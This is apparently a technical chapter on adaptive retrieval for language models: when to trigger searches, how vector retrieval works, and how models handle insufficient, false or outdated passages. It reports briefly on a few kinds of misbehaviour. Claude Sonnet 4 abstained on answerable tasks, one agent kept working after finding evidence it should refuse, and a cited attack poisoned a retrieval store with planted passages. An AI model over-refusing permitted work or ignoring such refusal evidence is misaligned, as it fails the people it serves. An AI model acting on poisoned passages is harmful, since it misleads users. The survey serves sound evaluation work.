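Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, each search subtracts 0.05 points, and the model is right 80% of the time when it reads retrieved passages.

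| Question | p | a | Gain from searching | Gain minus cost | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birthplace of an obscure organ builder | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | retrieve |
| Birthplace of a famous composer | 0.92 | 0.80 | −0.12 | −0.17 | answer from the weights |

For the second question, retrieval does harm even if c is zero. The break-even point is p = a − c/V, which is 0.75 here. But a also varies between questions. A search for a famous composer will probably find good pages, and if that raises a to 0.98, searching becomes worthwhile.

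If a wrong answer loses L points, V becomes V + L, because correcting an error avoids the penalty and earns the point. With the 3-point penalty discussed earlier, answering the organ-builder question from the weights scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average. Abstaining scores 0. Searching first scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 − 0.05 = 0.15 on average, which is only slightly better than abstaining but far better than guessing.

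The cost c includes money, computation and delay. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) puts the delay for a call to an external source at 100–500 milliseconds. A user would hardly notice one such call.

Neither p nor a is known before the system answers. Most triggers estimate p, or a quantity that tends to vary with it, and in effect treat a as constant.

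### Signals that can start a search

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) proposed one of the earlier signals for retrieval, the popularity of a question's subject. The model retrieves when the subject is too obscure for it to have learned much about. Popularity is easy to look up, but it is the same for every question about a subject, so it cannot separate a question the model can answer, such as where a famous footballer was born, from one it may not be able to, such as who taught him at school.

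Other triggers depend on the model's uncertainty as it writes. FLARE, from 2023, searches when the model assigns a low probability to the tokens it generates. DRAGIN, from 2024, combines the entropy of each token's distribution with attention weights, which describe how much the model draws on one token when processing another. SeaKR, from 2025, estimates uncertainty from activations inside the network, the kind of signal that separated famous from invented athletes in Bielik. In the *QuCo-RAG* tests (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), SeaKR required a lot of computation, at 9 to 14 model calls per question.

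Models can also be trained to decide when to retrieve. Self-RAG fine-tunes a model to write special tokens that indicate whether it needs retrieval and how good its response is. Adaptive-RAG instead predicts how complex a question is and uses that to decide. But complexity is a poor guide to how obscure the subject is, because a simple question, such as where an organ builder was born, can be about someone little known.

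QuCo-RAG, which Min's group released in December 2025, decides when to retrieve by counting how often names occur in the model's training data, rather than by using the model's confidence. The reasoning is that a model is unlikely to have memorised a fact about someone whose name appears only a dozen times in trillions of words.

Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, propose estimating such counts from a model's activations, which would remove the need to search the training data. They also distinguish missing knowledge from conflicting knowledge. If a model has read about several successive head coaches of Chelsea, they would let it reason for longer about which one is current, and reserve retrieval for facts it never learned. That can work if the training data included the latest appointment, but longer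 reasoning will not produce the new coach's name if the club has changed coach since the training cutoff.

### One question with two triggers

Min and colleagues illustrate the difference between DRAGIN and QuCo-RAG with the question "Who is the mother of the director of film Polish-Russian War?" The director is Xawery Żuławski, and his mother is Małgorzata Braunek.

With DRAGIN, the model begins answering from its weights:

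1. It writes that Igor Maslennikov directed the film. This is wrong, but the uncertainty is low, so DRAGIN does not search.
2. It starts to name the mother. At the token "Natalia" the uncertainty rises far enough to trigger a search.
3. DRAGIN searches for "Igor Maslennikov mother". Passages about Maslennikov cannot correct the first error, and the final answer is Natalia Maslennikova.

The model was confident but wrong at the first step. Any trigger that relies on the same confidence would put p, the estimated chance of a correct answer, close to 1 when the actual chance was poor. FLARE also built its query from the wrong director's name, and the model's final answer was "unknown".

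QuCo-RAG makes two kinds of check. Before the model writes anything, it extracts the named entities e from the question and looks up their average frequency in the training text:

$$\text{retrieve if } \operatorname{average}_e\; \text{freq}(e) < 1{,}000$$

Then, after each sentence, a small language model extracts the claims as triplets of a subject h, a relation r and an object t. QuCo-RAG counts the stretches of about 1,000 tokens that mention both h and t, and searches if any pair has a count of zero:

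$$\text{retrieve if } \min_{(h,r,t)}\; \text{cooc}(h,t) < 1$$

For the film question, the steps are as follows:

1. "Polish-Russian War" is rare in the training text, so QuCo-RAG searches with the original question. The model reads the results and names Xawery Żuławski.
2. The model then writes that his mother is Anna Żuławski. The two names never occur together, so the count is zero.
3. QuCo-RAG searches for "Xawery Żuławski mother", leaving out the suspect name, and the model rewrites the sentence with the correct answer.

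This example comes from QuCo-RAG's developers and, unsurprisingly, shows the method succeeding. The method can miss false claims about two names that often occur together. A former mayor of Lyon and the city must appear together in thousands of passages, so the count gives no warning when a model names the wrong mayor. Min and colleagues examined false sentences from questions that QuCo-RAG had answered wrongly, and found that the co-occurrence check had flagged 52% of these sentences on one dataset and 47% on another. Most of the missed sentences stated the wrong relation between two names that are in fact related. The sample leaves out questions that the check helped to correct, so the check's detection rate over all questions is probably higher.

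Requiring the whole phrase "h r t" to appear in the training text raised the detection rates to 81% and 77%. Accuracy rose by about 2 points, but searches increased by 39–51% because many true statements never appear in exactly those words.

The first check averages the counts of the names in a question, so one common name can raise the average even when another name is rare. If a question mentions an organ builder with 40 occurrences and Paris with 3 million, the average is about 1.5 million and the check does not start a search. Using the rarest name's count instead would fix this, but it barely changed accuracy in the tests (31.6% against 31.5% on one dataset), apparently because the second check compensates. QuCo-RAG also needs an index of the training text, which takes up 28 terabytes of disk space for OLMo-2, an open model family with public training data of about 4 trillion tokens.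 The index contains nothing about people or events that appeared after the text was collected.

### Results on multi-step questions

Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues (2025) compared many triggers for retrieval in *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge? Bringing Uncertainty Back Home*. According to Sah and colleagues, the comparison showed that simple uncertainty signals can compete with more elaborate methods. Dey and colleagues report early results that support this, using Llama 2 7B on the Natural Questions dataset. When semantic entropy triggered retrieval, accuracy was 5.9% higher than with no retrieval and 3.3% higher than with retrieval for every question.

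Min and colleagues had less success with uncertainty signals. They tested them on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, and the other columns give the average number of searches per question.

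| Method | 2Wiki accuracy | Searches | HotpotQA accuracy | Searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never retrieve | 28.5 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| Retrieve once, before answering | 28.9 | 1.00 | 29.7 | 1.00 |
| Retrieve after every sentence | 28.8 | 4.36 | 14.6 | 6.48 |
| FLARE | 26.2 | 0.93 | 15.3 | 1.69 |
| DRAGIN | 28.5 | 1.27 | 19.5 | 1.96 |
| SeaKR | 29.6 | 1.01 | 26.2 | 1.29 |
| QuCo-RAG | 41.7 | 2.50 | 35.0 | 1.70 |

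On HotpotQA, FLARE and DRAGIN did worse than no retrieval. How often they searched also depended little on how obscure the subject was. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, DRAGIN made between 1.2 and 1.3 searches per question, whether the question's names were absent from the training text or appeared in it more than 5,000 times. For questions whose names never appeared, accuracy was 12.8% without retrieval, 12.2% with DRAGIN and 22.8% with QuCo-RAG.

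QuCo-RAG's lead comes only partly from its timing, because it also writes a cleaner query, has the model redo the suspect sentence, and on 2Wiki searches about twice as often as DRAGIN. Using only the first check tests the trigger more fairly, because the query is then the original question, as it is when a system always retrieves once. For the 7-billion-parameter model on 2Wiki, accuracy was 20.1% without retrieval, 23.7% with one search for every question, and 27.6% with the first check alone, which searched 0.76 times per question on average. Choosing which questions to search for evidently helped, though by much less than the full system's lead suggests.

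The counts also work for models whose training data is secret, presumably because most developers collect much of the same public text. Using OLMo-2's training data as a stand-in for GPT-5-chat's, QuCo-RAG raised GPT-5-chat's accuracy on 2Wiki from 50.1% without retrieval to 59.7%. Searching once for every question gave an accuracy of 51.0%.

### Gains that are too large for the number of searches

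There is a simple check on any claim that a trigger improves accuracy. If the system gives the same answer whenever it takes the same action, the trigger can only change the result for questions on which it departs from the baseline. With π as the share of questions that lead to a search,

$$|A_{\text{trigger}} - A_{\text{never}}| \le \pi, \qquad |A_{\text{trigger}} - A_{\text{always}}| \le 1-\pi$$

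where each A is an accuracy between 0 and 1. A trigger that searches for 1 question in 100 cannot be more than 1 point better than never searching.

This matters for TARG, a trigger that Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, presented in November 2025. The model first writes 20 tokens of an answer without retrieval. For each token, TARG takes the gap g between the two highest logits and averages a quantity that shrinks as the gap widens:

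$$U = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=1}^{20} e^{-g_t/3}$$

A gap of 6 contributes 0.14, and a gap of 0.6 contributes 0.82. If U exceeds a threshold, the system retrieves five passages and starts again. The method needs no training and adds little delay because the draft is short.

Wang's group tested it with two models on questions from three datasets. Accuracy is again the percentage of exact matches.

| Model and dataset | Never | Always | TARG | Questions searched |
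| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 60.8 | 57.6 | 62.2 | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 20.0 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NQ-Open | 38.8 | 37.4 | 39.6 | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 80.8 | 67.6 | 83.8 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 35.2 | 24.8 | 36.6 | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ-Open | 53.8 | 48.6 | 57.6 | 0.8% |

With Llama on TriviaQA, TARG searched for 1 question in 1,000, and accuracy rose by 3 points. On NQ-Open it searched for 0.8% of the questions, and accuracy rose by 3.8 points. So few searches cannot explain gains this large. Random variation in the answers should not be the cause either, because the models always chose the most probable token. Something else must have differed between the runs with TARG and the runs without retrieval, and the same difference could have inflated the other gains. TARG does reduce the number of searches, but the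 improvements in accuracy need an independent test.

Retrieval also lowered accuracy in every row. Under those conditions, almost any trigger that rarely searches will beat constant retrieval, regardless of which questions set it off.

Another analysis by Wang and colleagues shows why an estimate of p is not enough. Among the questions that TARG rated as uncertain, they counted how often retrieval corrected a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one. For Llama on NQ-Open, it corrected answers to 5.8% of all questions and spoiled answers to 10.2%. Retrieval did more harm than good in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The retriever was bad at finding answers to the questions the model was unsure about. For their retriever, these figures contradict the group's assumption that retrieval helps on average when uncertainty is high, although the group read the analysis as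 support for it.

A threshold tuned on one dataset may not suit another. With Llama and a different retriever, TARG reached 83.6% on TriviaQA with a threshold chosen for that dataset, but 68.2% with one chosen for NQ-Open. The lower score is close to the 66.8% from always retrieving.

### Asking current models how sure they are

Sah and colleagues had no usable token probabilities for the models they studied, so they tested a retrieval trigger that needs only text. The model gives a provisional answer and states its confidence. If that confidence is below a threshold, the system fetches up to five passages and asks the model again. Otherwise, it returns the provisional answer.

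In July 2026 they tried this with models that their access provider listed as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, SQuAD, TriviaQA and MuSiQue. The F1 score in the table measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
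| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Retrieve for randomly chosen questions | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| Retrieve when stated confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
| Better of never and always, chosen afterwards | 0.523 | 3.97 | 1,055 |

The confidence trigger and the random policy searched for the same number of questions, about 79%. Skipping a fifth of the searches saved roughly 165 tokens per question, but asking for a provisional answer and a confidence level added about 500. The method therefore suits systems in which searches are expensive relative to tokens.

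The trigger's lead over constant retrieval is only 0.016, and some of that cannot come from choosing better when to search. GPT-5.5 fell below the threshold on every 2Wiki question, so both policies always searched, yet the trigger scored 0.015 higher. On Natural Questions, GPT-5.5 searched for 98.8% of the questions, so better choices could have gained at most 0.012, but the actual gain was 0.034. Differences in the prompts or random variation in GPT-5.5's answers may account for the rest. After correcting for the number of tests, Sah's group found a significant difference from constant retrieval in 3 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Two of the three favoured the trigger, including GPT-5.5 on Natural Questions.

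Gemini gives a better test because it searched for only 63% of the questions. On TriviaQA it searched for 19% and scored 0.765, compared with 0.742 for constant retrieval and 0.756 for no retrieval. On Natural Questions it searched for 45% and scored 0.368, well below the 0.415 for constant retrieval, so it was confident about many answers that a search would have improved. Across all three models, uncertainty predicted with an AUROC of 0.628 whether retrieval would help, so stated confidence is only a weak guide to when to search.

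Always picking the better of the two fixed policies' answers would have scored 0.523, which leaves considerable room for improvement. However, part of that score would come from random variation in the answers.

### When an agent decides repeatedly

A search agent works through a task in many steps and can search at any of them. The formula still applies, but p becomes the chance that the whole task succeeds if the agent carries on without searching, and a becomes the chance that it succeeds if the agent searches now.

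We can calculate the value of the first search in the film question using invented numbers. The model names the right director 30% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after a search. A later search then finds the mother 80% of the time if the director is right, and never if the director is wrong. The agent's probability of success is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 without the first search and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with it, so the first search is worth 0.48V. A more thorough search for the mother can't help an agent that has the wrong director, which is why DRAGIN's search came one step too late.

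The agent also needs a rule for when to stop searching. If another search would raise its chance of success from 0.85 to 0.87, the gain of 0.02 is smaller than a search penalty of 0.05, so it should answer now. Repeating a query that has already failed is usually worth even less, because it tends to return the same passages.

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the system checks after each of 20 sentences, 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of answers will have at least one, assuming the errors are independent. Wang's group saw a similar effect when they let TARG reconsider its decision during the answer. With the same threshold, the share of NQ-Open questions that led to a search rose from 6.2% to 88.2%. Accuracy fell from 39.0% to 38.8%, and the time per question rose from about 4 seconds to 21.

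Confidence at each step is also a weak guide to the outcome. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent can be calibrated at every step and still be badly calibrated about the task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, states 90% confidence at each, and is right 90% of the time at each. The chance that all ten steps are right depends on how the errors are spread across tasks. It is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% if the errors are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and zero if no two ever occur in the same task.

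An agent's errors at different steps tend to be related, since each step builds on what the agent wrote before. In experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in a task. This late overconfidence is a particular problem for search because it is likely to make an agent stop too early.

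Delays also add up. Zhang and Pei note that a single request to a "deep research" system may involve hundreds of searches. At 100–500 milliseconds each, 300 searches made one after another take between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes. Their system reduces the wait by predicting 8 to 16 tokens ahead that the model will become uncertain, and searching while the model continues to write. A model that produces a token every 20 milliseconds takes 320 milliseconds to write 16 tokens, which would completely hide many such searches. Zhang and Pei report 43.5% less total delay than with ordinary retrieval, with answer quality within 1%.

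They also train their predictor partly on the quantity in the formula. For each training question, they subtract the accuracy without retrieval from the accuracy with it, and use the sign of the difference to label when a search was worthwhile. The sign directly estimates whether a exceeds p, but only for the question as a whole and with the retriever used in training.

### The case for always retrieving

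The main argument for always retrieving, made by Min's group, is that a needless search causes a slight delay, while a missed one can leave a false answer uncorrected. In the formula, c is tiny compared with V, so a system should search whenever a is even slightly above p. Triggers are also unreliable where mistakes matter most. DRAGIN failed on a confident error, QuCo-RAG misses false claims about names that belong together, and neither can detect that a fact has changed since training. A search could help in all three cases.

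Some results support this view. In the July 2026 study, always retrieving was significantly better than never retrieving in 11 of 18 combinations and significantly worse in none. When Sah's group tuned the thresholds on separate questions, the best setting for GPT-5.5 and Gemini was to search unless the model reported complete certainty.

A needless search can reduce accuracy as well as cause a delay. Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 80.8% to 67.6% when Wang and colleagues gave it passages for every question. Searching after every sentence reduced OLMo-2's accuracy on HotpotQA by almost 10 points. In the formula, a was below p for many of these questions, and making searches faster or cheaper would not have changed that.

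The strength of this reply depends on the retriever and the measure. Exact matching counts "Lyon, France" as wrong if the reference says "Lyon". In Min's tests, one search per question cut Llama 3 8B's exact matches on 2Wiki from 29.5% to 12.9%, but F1, which allows for differences in wording, fell only from 37.7% to 29.2%. A better retriever would also raise a, and so increase the number of questions for which searching is worthwhile.

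Searching once before answering therefore seems a sensible default for factual questions put to a current model, especially if the answers can change with time. An operator can test this by running a few hundred typical questions with and without retrieval and comparing the number of right answers. If retrieval turns a noticeable share of right answers into wrong ones, it is worth adding a trigger that decides when to search, with a threshold tuned on the same kinds of question. Searching again after every sentence needs a separate test, because its effect depends on the model. In Min's tests it did worse than a single search on both datasets with the OLMo-2 and GPT models, but better on both with Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3 8B.

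## How retrieval answers the query and where it fails

Once a system starts a search, it has to find the few passages in its store that are relevant to the question. A store can hold millions of passages, so most systems compare vectors representing the question and the passages, which is much faster than having a language model read the text.

### One query, from question to answer

Wang and colleagues used a typical set-up in their tests of TARG. They cut English Wikipedia articles into passages of about 1,000 characters, each overlapping the next by 100. An *encoder*, a network trained to give similar vectors to texts about the same thing, turned every passage into 768 numbers, and they scaled each vector to length 1. All of this happens before any question arrives. The system then handles a question in five steps:

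1. It writes a query, which can simply be the user's question.
2. The encoder turns the query into a vector h, also of length 1.
3. The system computes the similarity between h and the vector d of each stored passage, and ranks the passages.
4. It adds the five highest-ranked passages to the prompt, cutting them short if they exceed a limit.
5. The language model reads the prompt and writes an answer.

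The similarity is the inner product of the two vectors:

$$s(q,d) = \sum_i h_i\, d_i$$

For vectors of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With three numbers instead of 768, the question about the organ builder's birthplace might become (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Stored passage | Vector | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
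| Life of the organ builder | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 |
| History of a cathedral's organ | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 |
| Train timetable | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The model can then copy the birthplace from the first passage. The model's weights stay the same, so an operator who corrects the passage also corrects later answers that rely on it.

Some retrievers compare words instead. Sah and colleagues scored passages by the words each shared with the question, giving more weight to rare words. This works well for unusual names but can miss a passage that makes the same point in different words. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) combined a word-based score and an encoder's score with equal weight.

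### Mixing a lookup into each token

A *nearest-neighbour language model*, a design from 2019, uses its store differently. Each entry pairs the model's activations at some point in a text with the token that came next. Before writing each token, the model finds the stored activations closest to its current ones. The tokens that followed them get a share of probability that shrinks with distance, and the model mixes the result with its own prediction:

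$$p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{lookup}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(y)$$

Suppose the organ builder was born in Metz. The model gives "Metz" a probability of 0.02, but entries followed by "Metz" have 80% of the weight in the lookup. If λ is 0.25, the mixed probability of "Metz" is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.215. That may be enough to make "Metz" the most likely token if the model spread its probability over many tokens. If the model gave "Lyon" 0.90, "Lyon" would still have at least 0.675 after mixing.

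The lookup can also produce a confident prediction from neighbours that don't resemble the current text. The weights often come from applying softmax to the negative distances, and softmax depends only on the differences between them. Two neighbours at distances of 2 and 5 get weights of 95% and 5%, and so do two at 102 and 105, although neither of the distant two resembles the current text. With a fixed λ, the lookup contributes a quarter of the prediction in both cases.

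### Naming images from a labelled store

An image classifier can use a store of labelled photographs to name classes that its output layer lacks. The system computes the features of a new photograph, finds the most similar stored features and returns their label. In the earlier example with two features, the store might hold a cat at (2, 0.5), a dog at (0.5, 2) and a fox at (1.5, 1.5). A new fox at (1.4, 1.6) has a similarity of 0.82 to the cat, 0.89 to the dog and 0.998 to the fox. Adding the fox class required one labelled photograph and no training.

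This works only if the network's features separate the new class from the old ones. The aeroplane whose tail fin produces features of (2, 0.5) would match the stored cat exactly, and adding photographs of similar aeroplanes would only create a tie between the two classes.

For a model that matches images with text, the store can be a list of names. In Rozumnyi's tests, including the correct names in the list cut the best model's FPR@95 from 51.3% to 6.0%, though the model could be less accurate at choosing the exact name than at flagging the image.

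### A search always returns something

A search that returns the five highest-ranked passages will do so even if nothing in the store is relevant. For example, a search for the theorem credited to two fictitious mathematicians might return passages with similarities of 0.31, 0.30, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.25, where the top passage is about a different theorem. If the system gives these passages to the model as reference material, the model may describe that theorem under the invented name.

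A minimum-similarity test can prevent this:

$$\text{use the passages if } \max_d s(q,d) \ge \lambda, \quad \text{otherwise treat the search as failed}$$

An operator can set the threshold λ in the same way as for an OOD detector. If 190 of 200 questions known to be answerable from the store have a best match of at least 0.52, then λ = 0.52 accepts 95% of them. The theorem's best match of 0.31 is below this threshold, so the system can try another store or reply that it found nothing. The operator has to measure these scores for each encoder, because a similarity of 0.31 can be low for one encoder and ordinary for another.

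*Do You Know What You Are Talking About?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this score on two medical stores. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions written for each store from questions in other collections.

| Store | Other questions | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical textbooks | Medical exams (MMLU) | 0.854 |
| Medical textbooks | Biomedical research (PubMedQA) | 0.962 |
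| Medical textbooks | General knowledge (TruthfulQA) | 1.000 |
| PubMed abstracts | Biomedical research (BioASQ) | 0.657 |
| PubMed abstracts | Medical exams (MMLU) | 0.744 |
| PubMed abstracts | General knowledge (TruthfulQA) | 0.998 |

The test rejects questions about unrelated subjects almost perfectly but does much worse on related ones, as detectors do with images. The low figures for related questions may understate its accuracy, because the study counted every question from another collection as unanswerable, and some of the BioASQ questions could well be answerable from PubMed abstracts.

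An operator who has no record of answerable questions can set the threshold with questions that a language model writes from the stored passages. On the PubMed store, a threshold set this way caught 99.6% of the general-knowledge questions, the same share as a threshold set with real questions.

An encoder is a neural network with its own training data, so it can also fail on unfamiliar subjects. Of the six encoders in the study, MedCPT, trained on biomedical text, led to the most accurate answers to medical exam questions but was the worst at detecting questions outside the store. It was worse at telling everyday common-sense questions from medical ones than at telling biomedical research questions from medical ones, although the everyday questions are much further from medicine. Training on medical searches probably did little to teach it to represent everyday questions distinctly.

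### Relevant passages that lack the answer

A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks which laboratory's Room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page is highly relevant, but it doesn't mention the laboratory (CERN).

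*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as *sufficient* if it supports a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The definition does not require the supported answer to be true, so a system can apply it without knowing the correct answer.

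In 93% of 115 cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels of whether the supplied passages were sufficient to answer the question. The researchers then used it to label questions from three benchmarks. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, it labelled the passages insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

Insufficient passages can still be useful. Leading models of the time answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Some of these answers came from memory or a lucky guess between two options, but in other cases the passage supplied a link the model lacked or clarified the question. *Sufficient* also treats every partial answer alike. *CLADE* (2026) examines one kind, in which a passage names an organism's family but not the organism, and a model may guess the organism instead of abstaining.

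### Whether passages make models answer when they should abstain

Joren's group found that models abstained less when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%. These figures include questions that the passages do answer, so part of the fall is what retrieval is meant to achieve. Gemma's result is more worrying, because it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones, though questions with insufficient passages are probably harder too.

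More recent results differ. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measured how often models abstained on questions they could not answer from the store or, as far as an audit could tell, from their weights. It compared abstention rates with no search, one search and repeated searches. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct abstention, no search | One search | Repeated | Accuracy, one search | Repeated |
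| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0 | 70.3 | 52.7 | 73.9 | 76.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 87.7 | 84.0 | 56.8 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 6.7 | 73.7 | 62.0 | 69.7 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 76.4 |

One search made all five models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, the opposite of what the 2024 study suggests. Without retrieval, 32.4% of replies to these questions falsely denied the question's premise rather than inventing an answer, for example by claiming that an event had not happened. With one search, this fell to 13.8%, so part of the improvement came from models admitting that they did not know instead of denying the premise.

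Repeated searching undid some of the gain. Compared with a single search, it raised accuracy by 0.2 to 3.0 points but lowered correct abstention by 3.7 to 17.6 points. More searches return more related material, any of which might look like an answer. Agents can also keep working after finding evidence that they should refuse. In *HopRefusalBench* (2026), which gives search agents questions they should refuse, Kimi-K2.6 did this in over half of the runs in which it had found that evidence.

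Models still have trouble when the defect in the passages is subtle. *RefusalBench* (2025) started from 100 questions that every leading model in the study answered correctly, then altered the material so that the right response was to refuse. According to Setiawan's summary, models refused correctly less than half the time when the question involved several documents.

### What one instruction changes

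The wording of the prompt may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on three-part questions with material that often covered only some of the parts. According to the material in one case, a visa applicant pays a health surcharge, and family members have the same entitlement to care as the applicant. The material left out what the surcharge pays for, but a reader could easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

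When the prompt only introduced the text as reference material, Claude made unsupported claims for 71% of the parts that the text did not cover, and Llama did so for 90%. After Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and point out anything it did not cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Llama also began to withhold answers to 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations. For example, according to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but a model answered with an unqualified "no". The rate of such errors is uncertain because it depends on which model grades the answers. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 2% of Claude's answers on covered parts contained an added claim, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, 17% did. The instruction had a large effect on uncovered parts with both judges. This was a pilot with 30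 cases, all written by one person.

The same kind of instruction does harm when a search fails to find relevant text. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that answered 83.7% of questions about well-known subjects correctly from memory. When it was told to answer only from the supplied text and was given three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 attempts. It also did about six points worse with its normal search results than with no passages. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers from memory but reported "Not enough information" after a search. The comparison is not exact, because answering from memory required a different prompt. Still, an operator who forbids answers from memory needs a retriever that rarely misses, or a rule that allows such answers when a search fails.

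### False, conflicting and outdated passages

Setiawan tested whether models that abstain when the answer is missing also abstain when a passage is false. He took a passage that answered the question, replaced the answer with another name of the same type, such as Anne Archer for the singer Tami Lynn, and mixed the passage with four others that did not contain the answer. He tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and instructed them to abstain if the text was insufficient.

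When no passage contained the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. With the false passage, they answered 41.6% on average. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% were correct.

These models could answer only 12% of the same questions from memory, so in most cases they had little reason to doubt the passage. A person who knew nothing about the song would probably also believe that Anne Archer sang it. The test counts any answer as a failure, but it shows that checking whether a text contains an answer does not establish whether the answer is true.

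Larger models can answer a question correctly without retrieval and still repeat the error in a false passage. Setiawan describes how Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models tended to give their memorised answer when a passage contradicted it. Xie and colleagues (2024) traced this to crude edits in the passages, and found that leading models readily switched to the passage's answer if the text was coherent and convincing. Switching is useful when the passage is newer than the model's training data, but harmful when the passage is false.

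Sources can also contradict one another. Liu and colleagues (2025), whom Setiawan cites, found conflicting information in about a quarter of the sets of passages retrieved from the web. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models relied on a single source when the evidence conflicted. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the contradiction in every such task and abstained. But it also abstained, on average, on 25.9% of tasks it had enough information to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its perfect result may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to abstain.

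An outdated store produces the same error without anyone altering it. Rashtchian and Juan mention the question of how many food allergens require labelling in the United States. The answer has been nine since sesame was added in 2023, so an older page would support eight. That page would also count as sufficient under Joren's definition.

Zou and colleagues (2025), also cited by Setiawan, deliberately tampered with the store by adding five passages per target question. They reported that the attack succeeded in over 90% of attempts on two question sets.

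An operator can sometimes tell that a store no longer suits its users by comparing recent questions with earlier ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues computed similarity-based scores for 50 questions from each group and measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. When 30% of the new questions were about common sense, the test detected the change in every trial. For medical exam questions, which are closer to the store's contents, it needed at least 60%. The test only detects changes in what people ask, so if they keep asking about allergens while the law changes, the scores stay the same.

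### Checking the passages and searching again

Several systems grade passages before the model answers. CRAG, from 2024, scores their quality and takes corrective action, such as a new search, when the evidence is weak. SURE-RAG, from 2026, checks whether the passages are sufficient. In the 2024 study, models correctly answered 35–62% of questions for which a grader found the text insufficient. The simplest policy, abstaining in all such cases, would have lost those correct answers.

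Joren and colleagues therefore combined the grader's label with the model's confidence in its answer. They fitted a logistic regression to predict errors, which amounts to estimating the chance that an answer is correct:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0 + b_1 c + b_2 s)}}$$

Here c is the stated confidence, and s is 1 if the passages are sufficient and 0 otherwise. With invented weights of b₀ = −2, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1.5, and a rule to answer if the estimate is at least 0.65, the system would decide as follows:

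| Confidence | Passages | Estimated chance correct | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | sufficient | 0.79 | answer |
| 0.60 | insufficient | 0.45 | abstain |
| 0.95 | insufficient | 0.70 | answer |

This raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using confidence alone at the same share of questions answered. Gemma gained the most on HotpotQA but nothing on MuSiQue, because the fitted weight on sufficiency there was zero. Fine-tuning models to reply "I don't know" worked less well, as they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

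If the grader finds the passages insufficient, the system can also rewrite the query and search again. The *DeclineCraft* results suggest that rewriting has a modest benefit and a real risk, so it makes sense to grade the new passages too and limit the number of attempts.

### Checking the answer

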